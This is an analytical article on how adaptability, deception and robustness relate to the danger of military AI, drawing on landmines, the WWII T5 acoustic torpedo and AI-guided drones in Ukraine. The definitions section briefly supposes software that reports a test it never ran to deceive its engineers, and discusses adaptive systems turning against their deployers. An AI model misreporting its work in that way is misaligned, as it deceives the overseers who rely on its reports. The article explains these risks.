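# How adaptable and deceptive military AI must be to be dangerous

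## What adaptability, deception and danger mean for a weapon

Military artificial intelligence is software that does some of the seeing, judging or planning that people in an armed force used to do. It may pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer a missile on its final approach, or advise a headquarters. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Soldiers, researchers and diplomats have argued for years about how capable a military AI system must be before it can do serious harm.

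People disagree about how adaptable a weapon must be to be dangerous. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from using the same words for different things. Some people tend to think a cheap machine that finds and attacks a person is dangerous enough, since a landmine kills whoever steps on it without being able to think. Others expect an opponent who can hide, jam and trick to defeat any machine with less than human-level adaptability. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) gives an example that supports their view, in which Marines walked past a detector trained to recognise people by putting a cardboard box over their heads.

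An autonomous weapon is not necessarily a clever one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy could do little else. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The system's design and the procedures for using it both keep that person in charge, so whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what people choose to let it do as well as on what it is able to do.

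### Four abilities that people run together

Adaptability is the ability to keep succeeding by changing behaviour when conditions or the opponent change. For example, a sentry robot adapts if it repeatedly misses intruders at one gate and then starts watching another.

Robustness is the ability to keep working, without changing, under conditions or tricks that were not in testing. A camera tested only in sunshine is robust if it can still pick out a tank in a snowstorm without learning anything from the snow. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military readiness, applies the term to both ordinary changes in conditions and inputs crafted to confuse the system.

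*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a civilian robotics benchmark, separates robustness from adaptability by when changes occur. Before the robot starts, testers make changes of 22 kinds, such as a different camera view or unfamiliar objects, and hold them constant throughout to test whether earlier learning carries over. They introduce other changes during the task to test adaptation and recovery. Success after a mid-task change doesn't by itself establish adaptability, because a robot that succeeds by carrying on as before has again shown robustness. To establish adaptability, an observer has to see the robot's behaviour change.

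Deception means causing a false belief in someone in order to gain from it. An object can deceive without having a purpose of its own. An inflatable tank, for example, is a decoy, a false target that draws attacks away from real tanks. The soldiers who set it up intend the deception, and the enemy crew that hits it wrongly believes it has destroyed a tank. A system can also deceive its own side. Software that earns a score for passing tests might report a test it never ran, deceiving its own engineers.

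Tactical cunning is choosing moves, including feints and bluffs, by predicting what the opponent believes and will do. For example, a card-playing program has tactical cunning if it bets high on a weak hand because it predicts that the other player will fold.

A system can have any one of these without the rest. The card program may be helpless if someone changes the rules. The inflatable tank deceives but predicts nothing. An interceptor that flies to where it expects a pilot to turn shows some cunning but deceives nobody. Adaptability can even make a system less robust, since a machine that learns in the field can learn the wrong thing. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) warns that some of the examples such a machine learns from may come from deliberate enemy deception.

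### Dangerous to whom

"Dangerous" needs the same treatment, because people use it for at least four things.

A weapon can be dangerous to an enemy who resists, and armies buy weapons for this purpose. Countermeasures matter most against such an enemy. A countermeasure is anything done to make a weapon miss or fail, such as jamming, nets, camouflage or decoys. A weapon can also be dangerous to civilians, who seldom have jammers and may not know there is anything to evade. A weapon's failure against a prepared army is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless to civilians.

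Accidents and escalation cause harm that nobody intended. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon list of what can make an autonomous weapon fail, which includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys. So a countermeasure that an enemy uses to protect a target may also send the weapon somewhere else. Escalation here means that a false alarm, or an attack that no one ordered, leads a government to respond with more force than it otherwise would have used.

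Finally, a system can act against the people who deployed it. In *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (2015), published in an American military journal, Eshelman and Derrick asked what would follow if adaptive software became an adversary instead of a tool. They argued that it would not need hostile intent, and pointed to computer worms such as "I Love You" (2000) and "Code Red" (2001), which did great damage while carrying out simple goals that humans had given them. The worms are good evidence that simple software can do wide harm, but weaker evidence about software turning on its owners, since people released them to spread and they did.

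An improvement that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, distinguishes robustness from having an appropriate objective. More robustness should mean fewer accidents when the weapon is pursuing the right target, but it makes the weapon harder to stop when it is pursuing the wrong one.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) takes the demanding view of adaptability. It holds that autonomous weapons must be able to adjust their tactics and strategies to an adversary's unforeseen countermeasures if they are to be used safely in unpredictable surroundings. A weapon that can't do this is less safe to use, but not necessarily less able to kill.

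### Assumptions about the machine and its opponent

A threat model is the set of assumptions that a risk assessment makes about who attacks, what they can do and how the defender responds. A locksmith who expects a thief with a hairpin will build a different lock from one who expects a thief with a drill, and each lock is secure only against the kind of thief its maker had in mind. Threat models for weapons can be especially confusing because who counts as the attacker depends on what is being protected. An engineer building a drone would treat the soldier with the jammer as the attacker, while someone protecting a town would treat whoever sends the drone as the attacker.

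The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes a threat model in the engineer's sense. It requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", meaning opponents who study a system and change their behaviour to defeat it. The directive makes robustness a separate requirement and does not cover mines. Its standard is sensible for a buyer who wants a weapon that works and does not go astray, but it was not meant as a threshold for harm. A government or armed group with lower standards can field a weapon that would fail it.

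The results of any such model depend mostly on two assumptions: how capable the machine is and whether its opponent adapts. Capability is a matter of degree. A handbook chapter in Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues' *Responsible AI for Security Applications and in Armed Conflict* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who put "smart cameras" near the primitive end of a scale and humans at the other, and who thought there were really several scales, one for each kind of ability. "Simple" and "human-level" are shorthand for the ends. Whether the opponent adapts can change over time, since a person who is passive during the first attack may have worked something out by the third. Simplifying each assumption to two values gives four combinations.

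| | The opponent is passive | The opponent adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is simple** | Harm depends on how many machines there are, how far they reach and how reliably they find a person. | The opponent looks for a weakness. The machine keeps its effect only while the weakness stays hidden or the people behind it respond. |
| **The machine is human-level** | Much of the machine's ability is unnecessary for reaching the victim, though it may matter for planning or for choosing whom to attack. | Each side tries to predict the other, and cunning and deception can decide the outcome. |

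Arguments about military AI go wrong when someone applies evidence from one cell to another. For example, a detector's failure against inventive Marines is evidence about the upper-right cell but provides little evidence about the upper-left one.

### What changes: ordinary shifts and hostile ones

When the world changes, a system that has learned from data faces distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it receives in use. Let *x* be an input, such as an image, and *y* its correct label, such as "military truck". The training examples follow some joint distribution p(*x*, *y*), and a shift means that the data in use follow a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three ordinary kinds of shift.

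In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, and so p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when a truck looks darker but should still be labeled a truck.

In a label shift, the mix of labels p(*y*) changes, but objects with each label look the same as before, so p(*x*|*y*) is constant. Suppose a detector was trained on data from a front line where nearly every truck was military, and the residents of a nearby town then return with their civilian trucks. Each kind of truck looks the same as before, but many more of the detector's alarms will now be false. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class of object as label shift.

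In a concept shift, p(*x*) stays the same but p(*y*|*x*) changes. If an army begins to move its troops in ordinary pickups, for example, the images look the same as before, but their correct classification has changed. This kind of shift is hard for a system to detect because nothing in the images looks unfamiliar.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that whether a system fails after a shift depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes.

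Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, adds a fourth kind, adversarial shift, in which someone chooses the inputs to make the system err. Its purpose distinguishes it from the other three, since an opponent can produce any of them on demand. Smoke changes the inputs, a field of decoys changes the mix, and soldiers in civilian pickups change the right answer.

A test result is worth much less when someone is deliberately trying to defeat the detector. Nightfall comes regardless of a detector's weaknesses, but an adversary can probe for exactly the conditions that testing did not cover, as the defence white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a system against hostile disturbances instead of random ones, and uncovered failures that the system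 would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to encounter. A detector that succeeds in 99 out of 100 ordinary trials may fail every time against someone who has learned what caused the one failure.

### Where the adapting happens

If an opponent finds such a weakness and the weapon stops working, three kinds of change could make it work again. The weapon may change its own behaviour while in use. Its operators may use it differently, such as at another hour or for another task. Or engineers may collect data from the field, rewrite or retrain the software, and send out a new version.

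Kriuk calls a system narrow if, when circumstances require different behaviour, a human outside the system has to produce the change rather than the system itself. By this definition, even a very capable AI model is narrow if people have to retrain it or rewrite its instructions whenever its circumstances change. This is a severe use of the word, and by Kriuk's own account it describes every AI system deployed at scale so far. The definition is useful because it separates capability from adaptability, which people easily confuse.

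The three places differ in speed and in what can go wrong. A machine that learns as it goes may respond within a single mission, but it may also drift away from the behaviour its testers approved. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) finds a similar problem in periodic retraining and calls for monitoring and repeated testing in both cases. Operators can change their habits quickly, but only within what the machine can do. Engineers can repair more but take longer, and American rules, which don't bind the opponent, may slow them further. The Department of Defense generally requires a new review before development and another before fielding when a modified autonomous weapon's algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, differ substantially from what senior officials approved.

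Engineers also need to know when something has gone wrong, because they can't respond to a countermeasure that nobody has reported. In an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of these projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

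The phrase "adaptive system" is ambiguous because whether a system counts as adaptable depends largely on what an analyst includes in it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* makes clear that his system includes soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The drone may be the least adaptable part of it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should extend beyond the munition to the software that selects targets and directs force.

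We can use four questions to classify any case, from a mine to a language model (an AI system trained on text that can reason, plan and converse) that advises a general.

- Who is harmed: enemy forces, civilians, the side that deployed the system, or people caught in a war that an error made larger?
- Does the opponent adapt, and if so, how soon?
- Who supplies the adaptation on the weapon's side: the machine, its operators or its engineers?
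- Who is deceived, and by whom?

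## Landmines and homing torpedoes: weapons that cannot adapt

Once laid or fired, a landmine or homing torpedo follows a fixed rule until it explodes or breaks down. Mines still kill and injure thousands of people a year, but the German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War was having little success a month after its first big battle. Most of the difference comes from who the targets were and how well they could counter the weapon.

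### The mine's one rule

A mine's trigger applies a single rule. The mine explodes if the load on it reaches a set level or, in some designs, if something tugs a tripwire. Neither input indicates whether the person is a soldier or a child, or whether the war is still on. When peace comes, people press on the ground just as they did before, but nearly all of them are now civilians. This is a nearly pure case of label shift, and a mine cannot detect it. A mine comes close to meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon because nobody approves each explosion, although it "selects" targets only in a loose sense.

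The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of advocacy groups, counts the victims every year in its *Landmine Monitor*. The 2026 edition found at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, across at least 54 countries and areas, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That was the highest total since 2020. It includes casualties from other explosives left over from war, such as unexploded shells, so mines alone account for fewer. Many cases also go unrecorded, as the campaign's experts acknowledge in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr*. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make, caused 1,530 of the casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

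Human Rights Watch reports that at least 84 percent of the casualties, or 5,078 people, were civilians. Since 5,078 is only 73 percent of all 6,929 casualties, the 84 percent is probably a share of those whose status the researchers knew. Half of the civilians of known age were children.

Mines can stay live for decades. Croatia's war ended in 1995, but the country declared its mine clearance complete only in March 2026. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell and refugees went home. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a *Monitor* author calling this "a post-war crisis". Only Myanmar, where the war continues and nearly two-thirds of townships have some contamination, had more casualties, with 1,891. Common Dreams reports a cumulative count of 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024.

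### Why a mine can do without cleverness

Mines cannot seek out targets, but with enough mines and enough time, someone is likely to step on one. Suppose each step across a contaminated field has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a mine (an invented figure). The chance of at least one explosion in *n* steps is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. For a farmer who takes 1,000 steps a day across fresh ground, the chance is about 1 percent on any one day and 97 percent over a year. Real farmers lower the risk by keeping to paths they trust, but then they lose the use of the rest of the field.

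The deception in a landmine comes from the people who buried it. They gave everyone who came later the false belief that the ground was safe, and they may have died years before the victim was born. Some false beliefs are accidental, as when children pick up explosives because they mistake them for toys.

Villagers respond to landmines by avoiding certain fields, and charities train them to recognise the danger and send in clearance teams. But a family returning to a farm has no laboratory or navy to develop countermeasures, and someone who finds out what triggers a mine by stepping on it learns too late to avoid harm. Clearance works, but in Croatia it took about thirty years, and mines can keep doing harm while the response is that slow.

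### A torpedo that steered by sound

German submarines fired the T5 torpedo on a straight course towards where the crew expected a ship to be. When it came close enough, two underwater microphones in its nose took over the steering, one angled to the left and one to the right. If the signal was stronger on one side by more than a small margin, the rudder swung hard to that side. When the two signals were nearly equal, the torpedo either kept circling or returned to its original course, depending on a switch that the crew set before firing.

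The rule worked for both loud and quiet ships because it compared the sound on the two sides and ignored the overall volume. But nothing in it identified the sound as a ship's.

Its main targets were the escorts that protected merchant convoys. Escorts were hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes because they were small and fast, and often approached the U-boat head-on. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of a US Navy history of anti-submarine warfare, explains that their speed made them easier targets for a homing torpedo, because a faster ship is louder. The torpedo could home on a ship at 15 knots from about five times as far as on the same ship at 7 knots. The designers had also fixed the frequency it homed on in advance. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes the T5 as built to home on the propeller noise of an escort travelling at 10 to 18 knots.

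Acoustic torpedoes had their first large test in September 1943, when U-boats attacked two convoys in the North Atlantic. HMS *Lagan* lost her stern to one on the first night. Over the next few days the U-boats sank six merchant ships and three escorts, and lost three of their own, according to *Sixth Period*, another chapter of the same history. Acoustic torpedoes sank at least two of the three escorts. A German war order claimed 12 escorts sunk.

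Encouraged by victories they had mostly imagined, the Germans sent more U-boats against the North Atlantic convoys in October. They sank three merchant ships and one escort there and lost 22 submarines, and the acoustic torpedo had "singularly little success". The Allied countermeasure doesn't fully explain this result, because many escorts didn't have it yet. Aircraft destroyed 17 of the 22 submarines, and the Allies made the convoys harder to find by routing them around the U-boats.

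### The noise-maker

The countermeasure was a pair of steel bars or pipes that a ship towed about 200 yards behind it. Water rushing between the bars knocked them together, which made far more noise than the ship's propellers. The British version, Foxer, used two of these noise-makers side by side, and their pipes were about 20 decibels louder than a ship, or a hundred times as powerful. Underwater sound loses roughly 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a source 20 decibels louder than the ship can be ten times as far away and still sound as loud. The torpedo kept steering towards the stronger signal, as designed, and ended up weaving behind the bars.

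Tollefsen (2018), in *Canadian Innovations in Naval Acoustics from World War II to 1967*, describes how two scientists and a naval officer in Halifax designed a Canadian version, called CAT, on the evening they learned of the torpedo. They built it from scraps and bolts from around the laboratory, and crews were fitting it to ships within 17 days. Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs* dates the first experiments to 21 September, during the convoy battle, and the sea trials to the next day.

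The seventeen-day figure is a little misleading because the Allies had a head start. Intelligence had reported a German acoustic torpedo by early 1943, and navies were already towing noisy bars to set off mines that reacted to sound. An American noise-maker was in production by July, two months before the convoy battle. Most escorts didn't have the equipment until about the end of the year.

Because the torpedo followed a fixed rule, the Allies could also predict its path. American analysts drew families of pursuit curves to show how it would move past a ship towing a noise-maker. They were especially worried by one case, in which the torpedo overtook the noise-maker from behind, leaving the ship ahead of it and the louder sound behind it. Whether it turned round depended on how well it detected sound from the rear. The British feared that it detected very little from that direction, so they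 towed two noise-makers to ensure that one would always be off to the side. The Americans judged that one was enough, and one was much easier to handle.

In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine, U-505, with two T5 torpedoes on board. Measurements showed that the torpedo was much less sensitive to the rear than the Americans had assumed, which suggested that a single noise-maker would protect a ship poorly. But when the Navy ran 20 trials with the real torpedoes, a single noise-maker gave good protection. The torpedoes weaved so widely that none passed directly over it. Engineers explained the weave only after the war, when they found that sharp peaks in the noise-maker's clatter upset the steering circuit. The Allies had been defeating the torpedo for about a year with an incomplete and partly wrong idea of how it worked.

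### Measure and countermeasure

Each side then responded to the other. The Americans introduced a noise-maker that ships could tow at 8 to 25 knots, and told captains to keep any U-boat at least 20 degrees to one side of the bow, since a torpedo fired from dead ahead could hit the ship on its way to the decoy. The Germans reportedly ordered their crews not to fire a T5 near a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind the target. If crews obeyed, the noise-makers protected ships by keeping U-boats from firing. German engineers also developed a successor, the T11, to ignore towed decoys, but Germany surrendered before it was used in combat.

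People did all of this adapting. Operators changed when they fired the torpedoes, and engineers started work on a new model, but a T5 launched in 1945 was as easy to fool as one launched in 1943.

Both sides had trouble telling what was working. U-boat crews greatly overestimated their hits. Several Allied ships reported torpedoes exploding harmlessly in their wakes, and a submerged crew could easily have mistaken the sound for a hit. The Allies usually couldn't tell when a decoy had worked, because a torpedo it drew away usually left no trace. In one exception, reported by Legion Magazine, a telegraphist on HMCS *Grou* saw a torpedo blow up against the noise-maker behind HMCS *Waskesiu* in April 1944, leaving the ship unharmed.

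American analysts counted 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war in Europe, 32 on anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant ships. Seven of the ships were towing a noise-maker, and 40 probably had no countermeasure. These counts can't show how well the noise-maker worked, because nobody knew how many torpedoes the Germans had fired at each group. Later sources credit the T5 with more hits. Gregory's *Under Water Warfare* gives 77 hits from 464 shots, or 17 percent. NavWeaps puts the number of T5s used at 640, which would make the hit rate 12 percent if the 77 hits are right. Some of the misses were surely duds.

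The T5 remained dangerous, causing about 40 percent of the torpedo hits on anti-submarine ships between September 1943 and the end of the war. Even when the torpedo missed, the noise-maker used against it interfered with the ship's sonar, slowed its manoeuvres and revealed its approach to any U-boat in the area.

### The minefield that everyone understands

The two weapons suggest that a fixed weapon can harm people for decades if they don't respond, but loses value against an organised enemy once that enemy understands it. Minefields don't fit the second half of that claim well. Armies have understood mines for generations and still lay them to stop an enemy's advance. Ukraine's army knew how Russian mines worked in the summer of 2023, but dense minefields still did much to stall its counter-offensive.

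The T5's makers needed to hide how it worked, because once the Allies had a rough idea of that, they could exploit it with some steel bars. Minefields depend on hiding where the mines are, which an enemy can't learn from knowing how the trigger works. An army can find the mines and clear a lane through them, but this takes time, and delay is usually what the defenders wanted. The mines can't adapt to being cleared, but the defenders can respond, since they tend to keep a minefield within range of their guns and can lay more mines behind the clearance team.

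So the claim holds only where understanding a weapon leads to an easy countermeasure. The noise-maker was a fairly easy countermeasure to the T5 torpedo. Nobody has found an equally easy way to clear a large minefield under fire, although an army with time and equipment can clear the same field by well-understood methods when no one is shooting at it.

### A ban based on effects

Governments banned antipersonnel mines because of what they do to people. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, in force since 1999, prohibits their use, stockpiling, production and transfer, and requires members to destroy their stocks, clear their land and help victims. It covers any mine designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person and to injure or kill. The ban applies however simple or sophisticated the trigger is, even if the mine switches itself off after a few weeks. It does not cover mines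 designed for vehicles. Diplomats at the current talks on autonomous weapons face a similar choice between regulating what a weapon does and regulating how capable it is.

The treaty has 162 members, of which 157 report having no stockpile. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Its effect on casualties is harder to judge. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, accounted for half of the recorded casualties in 2025, but countries at war are the least likely to give up mines. Joining does not by itself clear mines already in the ground, and 39 of the 54 countries and areas with casualties were members.

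The treaty had its first withdrawals in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, each with effect six months later (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five cited the threat from Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). These plans show what governments expect from mines, which is weaker evidence than results from a battle. Still, both governments plan to spend heavily on a weapon that every possible enemy understands.

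Ukraine remains in the treaty but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations for the duration of the war. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign against mines, argues that the treaty doesn't allow this. Ukraine has since made and used new antipersonnel mines, some of them 3D-printed and some dropped by drone. Their triggers follow the same rule as those of older mines, but drones let soldiers lay them without walking to the spot.

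## Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine

Like the acoustic torpedo, the guided drones in Ukraine mostly don't learn during a flight, but their makers can load new software onto the next drone before it takes off. The war is the best evidence so far that a fairly simple machine can be adaptable if the organisation behind it keeps updating it.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon on its final approach after a person has chosen the target. A drone that has only terminal guidance is therefore not an autonomous weapon. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have also used a smaller number of drones that do at least part of the target selection themselves, and news reports often call both kinds "AI drones".

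### What the pilot does and what the software does

Much of the fighting involves first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by hand while watching live video from a camera on board. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, describes two guidance products for these drones. A strike with either one goes roughly like this:

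1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target.
2. The pilot decides what to attack, marks it on the screen and switches the guidance on.
3. The software takes over the steering. One part follows the marked object through the video while another controls the flight.
4. If the radio link still works, the pilot may be able to make small corrections. If it doesn't, the drone carries on alone.

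The software only has to track one object in the drone's video and keep the drone pointed at it. It doesn't have to assess whether the object is worth hitting. Pilots expect it to hit a tank, but not a particular part of the tank.

Ukraine's "middle strike" drones, which attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front, leave more to the software. According to the defence ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator controls the drone until it reaches a chosen area, and the software then recognises military equipment, marks a target and steers towards it. The ministry says a person always decides whether to use such a weapon. But a person who approves an area rather than a particular target leaves part of that decision to the software.

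### Why jamming created the demand

An ordinary first-person-view drone needs two radio signals, one to carry video to the pilot and one to carry commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that each cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A pilot is therefore likely to lose contact with the drone in the last few seconds, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signals, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes interfere with Ukrainian drones.

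Losing the signal matters much less if the software has locked onto the target before the drone reaches the jammed zone. A delay of two to three seconds in the link also makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit by hand, and guidance avoids this problem. The guided mode takes less skill, which helps an army short of trained pilots. Soldiers can learn it in half an hour to a day.

Both armies also countered jamming without AI, by using drones that trail an optical fibre and so don't depend on radio. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how they turned to these drones in 2024 and early 2025, while guidance software still had problems. Guiding weapons by wire is decades old, and engineers used it against jamming because it worked before the software did.

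### The claimed gains

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, raising the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These numbers come from interviews, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. This is stronger evidence than one company's claim, but weaker than a side-by-side test of drones with and without the software would be.

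The rates don't quite fit the multiple, either. A rise from 20 to 70 percent is a 3.5-fold improvement, a rise from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold, and the midpoints of the two ranges give fivefold. The improvement also depends heavily on how skilled the pilot was without the guidance. Elsewhere CSIS puts the success rate of most cheap first-person-view missions at 10 to 15 percent and that of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent. Even a rate of 80 percent would be only 1.6 to 2.7 times what the skilled pilots already achieve.

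The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes one of the guidance products in the CSIS study, claims an improvement from 20 to 80 percent. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, which summarises a 2025 Kyiv Independent investigation, traces this figure to preliminary data from one brigade. The company also claims that its product makes missions two to five times as successful and adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone. These figures come from the seller, and a brigade trying out new equipment might well give it to its best crews or save it for clear days. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, warned in the same investigation that drone companies need a selling point and that AI is an attractive one.

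### June 2025 and late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and it gave several examples of the technology falling short. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years said it was still "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on first-person-view drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away.

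Some of the conflict with the CSIS figures arises because CSIS estimated how well a guided drone works, while the Institute mainly asked how many there were. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds, so about one in 200 had the software. But the manufacturer's complaint was about quality, and it is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 70 to 80 percent. Perhaps the products differed, or the people CSIS interviewed were recalling their better results.

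By September 2026, the software could do both things the manufacturer had complained about, at least on a test range. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a trial held by the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts.

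Two hits in three attempts is a loose test. A drone with a chance *p* of hitting on each attempt has a 3*p*² − 2*p*³ chance of passing. It would pass about 90 percent of the time with a hit rate of 80 percent, half the time with a hit rate of 50 percent, and about 10 percent of the time with a hit rate of 20 percent. Six passes out of seven are therefore good evidence that most of these products do much better than 20 percent in those conditions. The announced scenario didn't include jamming or decoys.

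Terminal guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on middle-strike drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem. The ministry reported in September that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. It didn't give totals, and the increase could come from using ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate.

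Most drones in Ukraine still lack terminal guidance. Military Times' *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that pilots were flying most drones by hand in June 2026. In September, Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) said that drones with AI functions were a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, and noted that nobody has a reliable count. The Institute's verdict on scale is therefore out of date for terminal guidance, although a small percentage of several million is still a lot of drones.

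### Russian drones that choose for themselves

Russia's V2U drone goes beyond terminal guidance. It flies to an area, recognises objects with a camera and an onboard computer, and can select a target without an operator. Early examples also had a mobile-phone modem, which would have let a person take control. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reports that by September 2025 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov had examined three that had no modem, and concluded that the drone no longer had any communication link for jammers to disrupt.

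Russian engineers adapted the V2U by removing its modem, and Ukrainian soldiers adapted in turn by shooting it down with interceptor drones. Telegraf called interceptors the only effective defence against the V2U, and a cheap one. The V2U is harder to jam than a piloted drone, but it seems no better at avoiding interceptors, and nobody can call it off once it is in the air.

Russia has put similar software into the Molniya, a cheap drone shaped like a small aeroplane. On 6 July 2026, one of them killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators think people programmed the drone to fly to the station and the software was to pick the exact target as it approached, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ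 самостійно обирають ціль* reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it got that far. The blast killed a 19-year-old student and fatally wounded two men.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good. It was flying in a group of about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas, and none of them was transmitting. Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted code and said it showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. All of these experts and officials were on Ukraine's side, but the reporters themselves saw the computers in two other drones.

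Whether the Molniya counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether its target was the petrol station, which people chose, or the propane tank, which the software selected. In the first case, the software only supplied terminal guidance. The distinction made no difference to the people standing nearby. They had no jammer or interceptor, and the drone killed them even though it failed at its task.

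Ukraine has also experimented with this kind of weapon. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in the summer of 2026 that a fully autonomous system had been attacking fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in tests, without killing any civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in an earlier Ukrainian test, around mid-2024.

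Russia did all this while far behind in general-purpose AI. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that it managed this by investing in narrow military uses instead. By September 2026 Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, thought that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*). In December 2026 the analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was using AI versions of the Molniya against Zaporizhzhia and of the larger Geran against Kyiv, but that their target recognition still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*).

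### What still needs people

Recognition software can usually tell a tank from a person, but distinguishing Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or soldiers from civilians, was still an unsolved problem when Bondar discussed it in 2025. Part of the problem is poor training footage. Ukraine has more than two million hours of combat video, but much of it comes from cheap analog cameras. Better cameras may not be enough, because the two armies sometimes use the same vehicles, and there may be no visible sign that a man in work clothes is a soldier.

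In battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect Russian tanks that pilots could pick out, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, April 2026). A German company in the same article claims that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. That figure measures the software's confidence, and a well-made decoy could also score highly.

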